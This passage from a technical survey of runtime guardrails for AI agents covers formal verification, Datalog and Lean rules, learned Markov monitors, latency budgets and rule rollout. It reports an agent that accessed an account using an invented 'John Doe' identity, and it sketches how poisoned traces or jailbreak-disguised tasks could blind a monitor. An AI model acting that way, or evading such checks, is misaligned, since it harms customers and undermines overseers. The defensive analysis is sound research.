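It means that if C_pre is true when the function p starts, C_post is true when p finishes. For refunds, C_post could include "if the answer is 'allow', the order's status is 'delivered'". The proof covers every possible order, whereas a test would try only a few. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work, up to a fixed number of attempts. Before the proof, the system asks the user about anything ambiguous in the request and runs automatically generated tests. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.

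On Agent Security Bench, a suite of attacks that includes prompt injection, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate against a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent from 51.9 per cent without a defence to zero. It also raised task success from 42.1 to 63.3 per cent. A guard model that received the same information and judged compliance directly also stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks.

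When the researchers added the parts of the system one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the proof step, so this benchmark cannot show whether the proof stopped any attack. Task completion depended heavily on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. The agent completed 38.1 per cent of its tasks when VeriGuard blocked the offending action, and 63.3 per cent when VeriGuard halted only the suspicious tool call, told the agent which policy the call had broken and asked for a new plan.

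A proof also can't show that the contract matches the written policy. If the model misreads "within 30 days of delivery" as "within 30 days of purchase" and writes that mistake into both the function and the contract, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the contract by hand.

At run time, another model call reads the agent's messages and other data to supply the function's inputs, which puts a model's delay and errors back in the action path. VeriGuard's instructions to the model include an example that shows the risk. The text asks for an email to one written-out address and to a second person identified only by name, but the sample answer lists addresses for both. If the model guesses an address like this, the proven function will correctly apply its rule to an address that nobody supplied.

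### Generated tests

ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, replaces the proof with software tests. Yu and colleagues describe how it compiles a policy document into guard code for each tool. A language model generates examples of calls that comply with the policy and others that violate it. The system turns these into tests and regenerates the code until it passes them. Zwerdling and colleagues also wrote 61 tests by hand to score the finished code, and ran the guards on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

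Tests can catch errors of meaning that NOMOS's checks on names and arguments miss. For example, a test in which the agent requests payment of an overdue bill would expose the inverted telecom rule. However, a model that misreads a sentence when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it writes the test examples. A test that starts with an already authenticated customer would also miss the authentication deadlock, because the fault lies in the steps leading up to authentication.

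### Rules in a logical language

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which they first called PCAS. It expresses policies in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. The shop's confirmation rule could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not Confirmed(a).
```

A Datalog rule can require the enforcer to deny action `a` if `a` is a refund and the facts don't establish that the customer has confirmed it. A rule can also refer to itself, which suits policies about where information came from. For example, a message counts as tainted if it depends on an untrusted document or on anything else that is tainted, so the rule covers any number of intermediate steps. Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer. FORGE's median decision time in the airline tests was below a millisecond.

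FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. The guarantee applies to the Datalog rules, not to the English policy. Operators can have a language model translate the policy, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the policy doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They therefore check that each requirement in the policy has at least one corresponding rule (coverage) and that each rule is based on a requirement in the policy (faithfulness). A coverage check should have exposed the clause on refund destinations that was missing from NOMOS's rules in the retail setting. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how many faults their checks found, as Yu and colleagues point out, so it is hard to tell how well the checks work.

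The newer paper tests FORGE with three recent models on all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks, though one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it. These gains are much smaller than those other researchers quote for the earlier version. Uchibeke cites a rise in policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent, and Yu and colleagues cite a rise in task success from 58 to 98 per cent on six selected τ²-bench tasks.

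FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. In those 33, success rose by 31.1 percentage points, a larger gain than across all 150. In the other 117, the rules blocked nothing, so any difference was due to chance.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. After refusing a call, their system can, without using a model, search for a similar call that keeps to the user's intention and prove that the policy allows it. In τ²-bench tests with five Qwen models, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and the guarded agents made none. The guarded result follows from the design, because the same policy both blocks calls and defines violations, so it provides little evidence about whether the Lean policy matches the written one.

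### Comparing rules with each other

The analysis that finds conflicts between Cedar rules can also check rules drafted by a model. For AgentCore, AWS lets an operator describe a policy rule in English. A model then drafts it in Cedar, and automated checks flag problems such as a draft that would permit or deny everything. Mondl and colleagues, whose work Yu and colleagues summarise, also automate the revisions. One program generates Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, and another runs Cedar's analyser on them, reports rules that conflict or can never apply, and sends them back for correction. The researchers then replay recorded behaviour of medical agents to estimate how much of the original instructions the policies cover.

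This kind of analysis considers every possible request, so it can find a conflict that no recorded conversation has triggered. It would catch the pair of discount rules that blocked every refund to gold-tier customers, but probably not the authentication deadlock. A rule that forbids all tools until the customer is authenticated is logically sound, because it allows requests from authenticated customers. The fault appears only if the analysis also accounts for authentication depending on one of the blocked tools. NOMOS records that dependency in a table that people have to fill in, and a Cedar policy cannot record it.

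An analyser also cannot detect whether a rule matches what the operator meant. If the shop intends a limit of $500 and the draft contains $5,000, the rule is valid and consistent but wrong. Someone who knows the policy still has to read the draft.

### Rules that the model never writes

Missing rules are harder to notice than faulty ones. Wang and colleagues measured both problems when they had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AGENTSPEC. For the household robot, 95.56 per cent of the cases that the rules flagged were hazardous (precision), and the rules flagged 70.96 per cent of all hazardous cases (recall).

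This means the rules would stop about 71 of every 100 hazardous actions, while raising only about three false alarms. AGENTSPEC allows any action that no rule covers, so the robot would carry out the other 29 or so. The researchers' hand-written rules had let no hazardous actions through. In the driving tests, o1's rules kept the car within the law in 5 of 8 scenarios, and the hand-written rules did so in all 8. o1 dates from 2024, so a newer model might leave fewer gaps.

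High precision can make a set of rules look better than it is. The operator hears about a false alarm because it leaves a refusal in the log and often an annoyed customer, but a missed hazard is logged as an ordinary completed action. If the shop judged its compiled rules only by their refusals, it would find nearly all the refusals justified and might conclude that the rules were working well.

Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, which makes some omissions obvious. If the model leaves out a rule that permits exchanges, every exchange fails and customers complain the same day. But if it writes a broad permission for refunds and leaves out the prohibition on refunds to other people's cards, those refunds go through unnoticed, as they would in AGENTSPEC.

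The shop can estimate its own recall by collecting refunds that staff have identified as improper and counting how many the new rules would have blocked. The estimate covers only the kinds of abuse that somebody has noticed.

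## Learning rules from recorded behaviour and updating them in service

An operator can also learn rules from traces of an agent's past runs. A trace lists the agent's tool calls and their results in order, and may include the conversation. This learning produces rules that the enforcer can apply with little computation, such as a table of probabilities or a numerical limit. Because traces contain only past behaviour, the operator has to revise the rules as the agent, its tools and its users change.

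### Estimating the risk of an unsafe state

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent without an enforcer and records every step. In some conversations, the agent issues a refund that the customer hasn't confirmed. The ProbGuard system, first released as Pro2Guard, can learn from these traces how likely the agent is to issue another unconfirmed refund. Wang and Wei (2025) contrast it with rules like AGENTSPEC's, which fire only when a violation is imminent or has already happened.

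People first choose a set of predicates. At each step of a trace, ProbGuard works out which predicates are true, and each combination counts as one abstract state. Three states are enough for a small example:

- **C:** the customer has confirmed the refund as it stands.
- **N:** the agent is preparing a refund that the customer hasn't confirmed.
- **U:** the agent has issued an unconfirmed refund, which is the unsafe state.

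ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. With invented counts, the shop's traces might give this:

| Current state | Next state C | Next state N | Next state U |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (1,000 steps) | 900 (0.90) | 100 (0.10) | 0 (0.00) |
| N (200 steps) | 100 (0.50) | 60 (0.30) | 40 (0.20) |

The figures in brackets are transition probabilities. They define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

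From N, the agent issues an unconfirmed refund at the next step with probability 0.20. It could also stay in N for one step and then issue the refund, with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The risk over two steps is therefore 0.26, so the probability of remaining safe is 0.74. From C, the only two-step route to U passes through N and has probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so the probability of remaining safe is 0.98.

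The operator sets a threshold, θ, for the lowest acceptable probability of remaining safe. If θ is 0.9, the monitor intervenes in N but not in C. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. ProbGuard normally considers the rest of the run instead of two steps. In this example, that would require a fourth state for conversations that end safely, since otherwise the agent would eventually reach U.

The traces contain no move from C to U, but the move may still be possible. ProbGuard can add one to the count of every move that domain experts consider possible. If they consider all three moves from C possible, the probability of moving from C to U becomes 1/1,003, or about 0.1 per cent.

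When the probability of remaining safe drops below θ, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to the model's prompt. The warning names the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The model can still take the unsafe action despite the warning.

### What the predictions achieved

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, using 30 traces per task to learn each chain.

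| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. Warnings preserved most of the robot's usefulness and removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs. An operator who can't accept the 14 per cent of runs that remained unsafe would need an enforcer that blocks.

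ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving car controlled by a mixture of neural networks and hand-written code. At a threshold of θ = 0.3, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in the safe runs. But some warnings came too late to be useful, including one only 0.34 seconds before a collision. At θ = 0.7, the warning for that collision came 23.87 seconds ahead, and the longest warning in any scenario was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run.

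Calculating a probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision for the robot. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance and look it up when needed. This reduced the delay to between 5 and 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 13 for 8 states, 28 for 16 and less than 50 for 32. Each extra predicate can double the number of states, so the five conditions in the shop's refund rule would give up to 32. In the driving tests, monitoring took about 101 milliseconds.

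The small number of traces makes the probabilities uncertain. Wang and Wei calculate that they would have needed 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks to be 95 per cent confident that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. They acknowledge that 30 traces are too few for this, and treat the tests as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice. More traces would not correct a poor choice of predicates. If the agent is more likely to skip confirmation after a customer has complained twice, and no predicate records complaints, the chain will average conversations with and without repeated complaints.

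Prediction is most useful when waiting until the last moment would leave the enforcer unable to prevent a violation. A car, for example, needs distance to brake. In another of Wang and Wei's examples, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The rule is broken when time runs out, so there is no final action to block. By contrast, the enforcer can block an unconfirmed refund when the agent proposes it, without estimating anything. For most tool calls, a learned probability is therefore better suited to deciding when to warn the model or involve a person than to replacing a rule.

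### Rules and limits that a model writes from data

A language model can suggest what to measure while recorded data supplies the number. *REINS* does this for driving. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, start with a general instruction such as "keep a safe distance" and have a model turn it into rules about measurable quantities, such as the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead. The model leaves the threshold blank, and the system calibrates it in one of three ways: as a fixed value, as a quantile of the recorded data, or as

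τ = μ + ζσ

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and ζ sets how unusual a value must be. If the shop's refunds averaged $60 with a standard deviation of $40, and ζ were 3, the enforcer would flag any refund above $180. This would catch the $6,000 refund on a $60 kettle that the written policy failed to forbid. It would also flag an honest refund on a $900 television, because the limit describes what is usual and not what the shop allows.

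REINS also uses the data to decide whether a rule should fire above or below its threshold. It compares the rates of unsafe outcomes on the two sides and chooses the direction that separates them best. However, the published formula uses the absolute difference, which is the same in both directions for a continuous quantity, so some other step must determine the direction. A reversed comparison produces the same kind of fault as the telecom rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills.

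While the car is driving, REINS retrieves the rules that fit the scene, scores the possible manoeuvres and simulates the best few with a learned model of traffic. This takes 1.9 to 4.6 milliseconds on average. If no rule fits well enough, GPT-4o generates a new one, which takes about 1.59 seconds. Meanwhile, a fallback chooses a manoeuvre in 2.6 milliseconds, so this doesn't delay the car. REINS stores the new rule only if all its conditions hold throughout a simulated continuation of the scene.

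Over 1,000 simulated highway episodes, the rule collection grew from 88 to 145, and the share of scenes requiring a model call fell from 70 per cent in the first quarter to 12.81 per cent in the last. By the end, 5.67 per cent of episodes included a collision, compared with 9.63 per cent when the researchers kept the original 88 rules. Of the 57 added rules, 54 passed an audit for consistency with driving guidelines. Cui and colleagues made the traffic deliberately difficult and don't consider these collision rates good enough for real roads.

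This design would be hard to copy in the shop. Traffic can be simulated because physics makes the next few seconds fairly predictable, but the shop has no comparable simulator for checking a new refund rule. REINS also never deletes a rule. That may be reasonable for rules about braking distances, but a refund policy can change overnight, and REINS would keep any permission learned under the old one.

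LiteTrajEval, developed at Huawei, learns rules from the text that tools return. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline stage that strips out details such as timestamps and request numbers, groups nearly identical outputs, and gives examples of each group to a language model. The model writes patterns that mark an output as a warning or an error. After an agent finishes a run, a program applies these patterns, shortens the trace to a fixed length, and calls a judge model once to score the run and identify the steps where it went wrong.

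LiteTrajEval evaluates finished trajectories and does not block actions. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it took between 12 and 63 seconds per run, which would be far too slow before each tool call. It is still useful evidence about learned rules, because the researchers tested the patterns without the judge:

| Failed runs | Detected by the patterns alone | Detected with GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
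| General tasks (Magentic-One) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 43 of 44 (97.7%) |
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 9 of 29 (31.0%) | 26 of 29 (89.6%) |

The patterns missed more than two thirds of the retail failures because many harmful actions don't produce an error message. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel only the garden hose in a larger order, but the agent cancelled the whole order and the tool processed the request without an error. All the runs in the test were failures, so these figures don't show how often either method would flag a successful run.

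An operator could use such a judge to search the previous day's traces for harmful actions, then write a rule for each kind it finds. The judge takes 24 seconds per run on average, but this would not delay anyone because the actions have already happened.

### What traces cannot establish

A trace shows which route an agent took, but not whether another route would have worked. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns traces of a recurring task into a fixed workflow. In three recorded runs, an agent had to request money from someone through a simulated payment app. It found the person in the app's friend list in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third. El Yadouni and Li at first concluded that the workflow needed both routes, but when they executed each route separately, the phone contacts alone were enough for all three runs.

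Learning guardrails from traces can also turn an agent's habits into requirements. If the refund agent has always looked up the customer's loyalty tier before issuing a refund, the learned rule might require that lookup, and the enforcer would then block valid refunds whenever the loyalty service was down.

The usual order of an agent's calls is a weak guide to which calls depend on which. El Yadouni and Li tested this on 3,350 synthetic travel conversations with known dependencies between calls. When they assumed that each call depended on the one immediately before it, only 58.4 per cent of the inferred dependencies were real. When they traced which earlier call had supplied a value that a later call used, 92.8 per cent were real, and the method found 94.3 per cent of all dependencies. They note that the data made some of this easy by marking every reused value.

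Tracing values would also miss rules that require the customer's confirmation. The customer's "yes" doesn't supply the order number, the amount or the card, so by this test alone a refund doesn't depend on it. The shop's policy requires the agent to ask, and a learner can't infer that requirement from the flow of data.

TraceCompiler reported an ambiguity instead of producing a runnable workflow from one set of traces. In those traces, an agent changed a music playlist to match a to-do list, but the logs did not record whether it had added or removed the songs. A rule learner could similarly pass a case to a person when the traces fit two opposite rules.

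Rare harms may be missing from the traces. If an agent does something disastrous in one run out of a thousand, the chance that 30 traces contain no example is 0.999³⁰, or 97 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of recording at least one would require about 3,000 traces. ProbGuard's added counts keep the model from assigning zero probability to an unseen move, but the probability it gets instead is set by convention rather than observed.

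Blocked calls create a different gap, because nobody sees what they would have done. Once the shop's enforcer blocks unconfirmed refunds, new traces contain no moves from N to U. A chain learned from those traces would rate N as safe, even though it is safe only because of the enforcer. An operator who then removed the rule as unnecessary would allow unconfirmed refunds again. The new traces also can't show which blocked refunds were legitimate. Staff could check by reviewing a random sample of refusals.

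Finally, an attacker who can talk to the agent can add to its traces. In the refund example, 800 conversations in which a fake customer properly confirms a small refund would add 800 moves from N to C. The probability of moving from N to U would fall from 0.20 to 0.04, and the probability of remaining safe for two steps would rise from 0.74 to about 0.96. The monitor would then stop intervening in N, although the agent would be no more careful with real customers. The added conversations would break no rules, so filtering out traces that contain violations wouldn't remove them.

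The points about blocked calls and poisoned traces are inferred from how these methods work, and the numbers are invented. They show that the problems are possible, but not how often they would occur in a real system.

### Getting a new version into service

Rules need updating whether people, a compiler or a learning algorithm produced them. El Yadouni and Li point out that an ordinary agent that reads a tool's documentation before each use can adapt when the tool changes, but a compiled workflow that skips this step may fail silently. They have not measured how long a workflow stays valid. Similarly, if a field in the order database is renamed, a rule that reads it could block every refund or none, depending on how the rule treats a missing value.

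PayPal has a detailed process for distributing rules. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe a gateway built on Envoy, an open-source program for routing network traffic. The gateway controls which AI models PayPal's staff and applications may use and how much they may spend. A separate PayPal system governs tool calls, but the steps for changing a rule would suit either:

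1. An administrator submits a change. The system validates it and checks it for conflicts with all the active rules. For example, it rejects a monthly spending cap that is lower than the weekly one. Some changes by a business unit also need approval from a central administrator, and nobody may approve their own.
2. The system saves the change along with a record of who made it. It then builds a versioned bundle, which is a single package with the rules and the other data they need, such as the company's reporting lines.
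3. Each copy of the gateway regularly asks whether there is a new bundle. If so, it downloads the bundle and switches to it without restarting, which engineers call a hot reload.
4. If the new bundle fails to load, the gateway keeps the last good version. A copy that has just started and has no good version refuses to handle requests.
5. The system reports the saved version and the enforced version separately, so an administrator can tell whether a change has taken effect.

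All of this happens outside the request path. In a benchmark with more than 2,200 requests per second, the gateway added a median latency of 4 milliseconds and a p99 of 11 milliseconds. The benchmark covered checking the caller, choosing the model and supplying credentials. Sasidharan and colleagues note that the delay in production depends on which policies are active.

With polling, copies of the gateway can briefly apply different versions of the rules. In the shop, one copy might refuse a refund under the new rules, and a retry might then reach another copy that still allows it. Comparing the version each copy enforces would reveal the mismatch.

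A hot reload can also arrive while an agent is working. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a design that prepares the new rules in the background and switches to them only between actions, so the old and new rules never both apply to the same action. Rules about sequences are harder to replace because the system also needs a way to handle the history the enforcer has recorded. AgentCore avoids this problem by ending every active session when the rules change.

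### Trial modes

A bundle can load correctly and still contain a bad rule. To catch this, an operator can run the rule in a trial mode, in which the enforcer logs its decision on each request but lets the request through. PayPal calls this shadow mode and uses it to test new controls before they block anyone. AgentCore has an equivalent setting, LOG_ONLY, which the operator later changes to ENFORCE.

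The shop could test the $180 limit on refunds with a trial that logs every refund the rule would have blocked but lets it go through. If most of the refunds logged after a week were for televisions, the limit is too low. If staff later found that several were fraudulent, the rule would be useful for catching fraud. The trial also lets the shop see how these refunds turned out, which it can't do once the rule is blocking them.

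For the same reason, a trial offers no protection, so if criminals are already exploiting a gap, the shop may prefer to enforce an imperfect rule immediately and correct its mistakes afterwards. Like a replay of recorded conversations, a trial can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, but it does use current requests and facts.

Some rules count past events as soon as an operator enables them. PayPal's spending limits include what a person has already spent in the current period, so a new monthly cap can block someone immediately. Likewise, a new limit of two refunds per customer per month would immediately affect customers who had already received two. Sasidharan and colleagues can test a draft limit against current usage beforehand to see whom it would block.

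When PayPal replaced the engine that evaluates its rules, it also ran the old and new engines in parallel and used a set of tests to check that they made identical decisions. This is a good way to detect accidental changes, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the old rules that the new engine reproduces.

A deliberate change needs a test in which the decision is supposed to differ. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, provide one in their work on teams of agents. They run the same scenario twice, once with a policy that forbids an action and once with a policy that permits it. The system succeeds only if it blocks the forbidden action and completes the permitted one:

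C = (1 − D) × A

D is 1 if the forbidden action runs, A is 1 if the permitted action completes, and C is 1 only when D is 0 and A is 1. An enforcer that still applies an old permission fails because D is 1, and one that refuses everything fails because A is 0. In one experiment, a reviewer that recognised the type of data but not the specific record withheld most of the forbidden data, but C was 0 in every case. When the researchers tied each permission to a particular record and added an enforcer that applied it, C was 1 in about 99 per cent of cases.

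Zhang and colleagues also varied the real policy and, separately, false claims about authority in the text that agents read. The system's actions followed the real policy and changed little with the claims. It completed 113 of 128 permitted actions (88 per cent), slightly below the researchers' target of 90 per cent. Updates need the same separation, so a message that the refund policy changed this morning should have no effect unless the change is also in the enforcer's bundle.

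### How long the old rules stay in force

Until an update reaches the enforcer, the agent continues under the old rules. Sharma expresses the exposure as a simple product:

actions under the old rules = action rate × update delay

Sharma imagines 5,000 medical agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour. If an organisation takes 14 days to review and apply a change, the agents make 5,000 × 100 × 24 × 14 = 168 million recommendations in the meantime. Sharma labels these as unsafe, but the total includes recommendations that would get the same result under the old and new rules. To estimate the harm, an operator also needs the share of recommendations for which the result would differ.

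If a shop issues 200 refunds an hour, a 14-day delay means that 67,200 refunds are decided under the old rules. If the new rule would change one decision in a hundred, 672 of those refunds are decided wrongly. With a one-minute delay, only about three refunds are decided under the old rules, and most likely none of them wrongly. Most of the improvement comes from shortening the human review, since cutting delivery time from one minute to one second would bring only about three more refunds under the new rule.

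Sharma aims to reduce the delay to less than a millisecond, but no measurement supports this design target. The target also covers only the application of rules that the enforcer already has. The time needed to send a new rule to thousands of machines still depends on the network.

When a new rule bundle fails to load, PayPal's gateway keeps the last good version, so a typing error doesn't stop everyone's work. But if the shop urgently forbids refunds to gift cards because of a fraud and that update fails to load, the enforcer will keep approving those refunds under the old rules, and its ordinary decision log will look normal. An alert when the saved and enforced versions differ for more than a few minutes would expose the problem.

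EHV instead requires each machine to confirm its rules once per fixed period, which Sharma sets at 60 seconds for the medical example. If a network failure lasts longer than that, the agents are designed to stop. At the example's rate, they could make about 8,300 recommendations under old rules before stopping, compared with 168 million over 14 days. However, a network failure of just over a minute could stop all 5,000 agents.

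Some components of an enforcer can also have the new rules while others still have the old ones. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a model selects an action under a stated version of the policy, and a separate program rechecks that version, along with the record, the operation, the destination and the user, before the action runs. With the same check in the shop, if one component approved a refund under version 12 and the checking program had since moved to version 13, the program would block the refund. The agent would have to resubmit it under the current rules.

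## Delay over a whole task and ways to reduce it

A customer waits for the whole task, so the delay from a guardrail includes both the checks and the extra model responses after refusals.

### A worked time budget

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, model an agent's running time as a sum over its steps. Each step takes the time the model needs to choose an action plus the time the tool needs to carry it out. With a check before each tool call, the sum becomes:

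task time = Σ (model time + check time + tool time)

This assumes one call per turn. If the model requests several calls at once and they run in parallel, the turn lasts as long as the slowest call. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more than one call in fewer than 10 per cent of turns in a set of long coding sessions, so the simple sum is usually close.

Suppose a task takes 20 calls, each with 4 seconds of model time and 0.5 seconds of tool time, and the guard model takes 600 milliseconds per check, about the same as StepGuard.

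| Guardrail or event | Calculation | Added time | Task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 20 × (4 + 0.5) | – | 90 s |
| A 1 ms rule on every call | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02 s | 90.02 s |
| A 600 ms guard model on every call | 20 × 0.6 | 12 s | 102 s |
| A 1 ms rule that sends 10% of calls to the guard model | 20 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.6 | 1.22 s | 91.2 s |
| Two refusals that each cost another model response | 2 × 4 | 8 s | 98 s |

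Two refusals add 400 times as much delay as all the rule checks in a task combined, and three add as much as running the guard model on every call. So if a set of rules wrongly refuses four more calls per task than the guard model does, the task takes longer with the rules, even though they decide each call 600 times faster.

These sums use average times, but if slow checks occur independently, 18 per cent of 20-call tasks include at least one check slower than the p99. To keep slow checks out of 99 per cent of such tasks, the operator has to look at the 99.95th percentile of check delay. In practice, slow checks tend to cluster when a server is overloaded, so fewer tasks contain one, but those that do may contain several.

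### Six guardrails on the same simulated robot

Timings reported by guardrail developers are hard to compare because each team uses its own agent and hardware. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on the same agent, a simulated household robot with GPT-4o as its planner, in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They used 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous ones, and disguised the dangerous ones with five kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get a model to do something harmful).

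The times below are averages per episode, meaning one attempt at a safe task. They exclude the planner and the simulator.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Guardrail time per episode | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% |
| AGENTSPEC | Fixed rules before each action | about 0 s | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, four set-ups each | A model trained to judge safety | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.6–34.1% |
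| RoboGuard | A model adapts safety rules to the scene, then a program checks the plan | 7.59 s | 23.9% |
| MADRA | Several model calls debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | A model reasons about each action and a program checks the resulting conditions | 22.81 s | 5.8% |

RoboGuard and RoboSafe enforce explicit rules, but they are slow because a model prepares those rules while the robot waits. AGENTSPEC's rules exist before the run, and its checks only compare text and states.

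AGENTSPEC was fast here but intervened in only about a fifth of the attacks. In its developers' own tests, a dozen hand-written rules had stopped every hazardous task. The checking mechanism is the same, so the difference probably comes from the rules and the attacks.

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also intercepted 91 per cent of safe instructions. The robot completed only 11.3 per cent of safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 64.8 per cent without a guardrail. Using Llama Guard to check only the text of the instruction took much less computation. It reduced harm to 20.1 per cent and wrongly intercepted 2.7 per cent of safe instructions.

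That set-up checked once per episode, before the robot started planning. Like Uber's guard, it did not check individual actions, so the 0.12 to 0.60 seconds does not measure the delay from running a guard model before every tool call.

The benchmark also reports total running time relative to the unguarded robot. This figure can make a guardrail seem faster than it is, because an episode that it wrongly stops ends early. Compared with no guardrail, the robot took 4 per cent less time with one EMBGuard set-up and 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe.

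When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-4o, the ranking stayed the same, but some results changed a lot. MADRA's harm rate rose from 13.4 to 24.6 per cent, and RoboSafe's from 5.8 to 15.1 per cent. An operator should therefore repeat such a test with the model that the agent will use.

### The cost of blocking and revising

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of making an agent revise rejected calls. It tests two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. A planner picks a strategy, an actor proposes a call, and a verifier accepts or rejects it, with one model playing all three roles. After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again, with up to three attempts per turn. The system fails open: if the verifier rejects the third attempt, the call still goes ahead.

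The table compares the plain agent with a version whose verifier has the domain's safety rules. A safe success is a task completed without any violation.

| Model and setting | Model calls per task | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 → 25.0 | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 13.1 → 26.3 | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 → 29.7 | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
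| GLM-4-9B, retail | 18.4 → 29.7 | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The verifier versions used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, with little change in task success. Tokens rose faster than calls because each call processed a longer record. The rejected attempts added no turns with the customer, so an operator who counted only conversation turns would miss the calls and tokens those attempts used.

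Sah and colleagues did not report the delay in seconds. If every call took 4 seconds, doubling the number of calls would add 80 seconds to the worked example. Some of the added delay comes from the planner, which the plain agent doesn't have, so verification alone adds less delay than these figures suggest.

The agents tested in the paper rarely succeeded, with or without a rejection. Across both verifier versions, they completed 21.3 per cent of tasks with no rejection or tool error and 18.7 per cent of tasks with rejections only. The paper describes recovery after a rejection as poor, with success rates from about 21 per cent down to nearly zero, but the zero result for GPT-OSS-20B in retail comes from three cases. Success was much lower, at 7.7 per cent, in tasks with both a rejection and a tool error, though harder tasks may produce more of both.

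More retries would probably not have helped. Over 95 per cent of the rejections were isolated. In 28 tasks the verifier rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason, and the agent completed only one of those tasks.

A program could check for the most common violation in far less time than another model call would take. In 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, the agent used an identifier that it had not obtained properly. In one, the customer didn't want to share any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results, but they did not test it. It would also need to accept details that the customer supplies, since the first look-up depends on them.

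### Sending only the difficult calls to a model

A cascade runs a fast check on every call and passes only the undecided ones to a slower check. Its average delay per call is:

average check time = fast check + (share escalated × slow check)

In the worked example, the mean delay per call is 1 + (0.10 × 600) = 61 milliseconds, about a tenth of the guard model's delay. The median is 1 millisecond, but the p95 is 601 milliseconds. If escalations occur independently, 88 per cent of 20-call tasks include at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), so most customers would wait for the guard model at some point.

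A rule can block a refund if the order hasn't arrived or the destination isn't on file. Only refunds that pass these tests need a model to judge whether the customer agreed. PolicyGuard divides calls more simply, running its verifier only on those that change data.

A cascade works only if the fast check escalates the cases it can't decide correctly. If it approves every message containing "yes", the guard model never receives "yes, but put it on my new card". Suppose that out of 100 improper refunds, the fast check blocks 50, approves 20 and escalates 30, and the guard model catches 27 of those 30. The cascade misses 23, and even a perfect guard model would reduce this only to 20. The operator can find wrongly approved calls by sending a random sample of approved calls to the guard model after they have run, which adds no delay.

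Escalating to a person adds much more delay. A single five-minute wait is more than three times as long as the whole 90-second task.

### Reusing verdicts

An enforcer can store a verdict and reuse it when the same call recurs. If a cache supplied half of the guard model's verdicts in the example, the task would take about 6 seconds less. A cache would save almost nothing for a rule that takes a few microseconds to check.

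The enforcer can reuse an earlier verdict only if the new call matches the earlier one in everything that affects the verdict, including the user, the relevant facts and the version of the rules. If the enforcer compared only the tool and its arguments, one approval to refund order 12345 would also cover a second refund of the same order. Adding the refund status to the comparison prevents this, but the enforcer then has to look up the status each time. Even a correctly matched approval can go out of date before the action happens.

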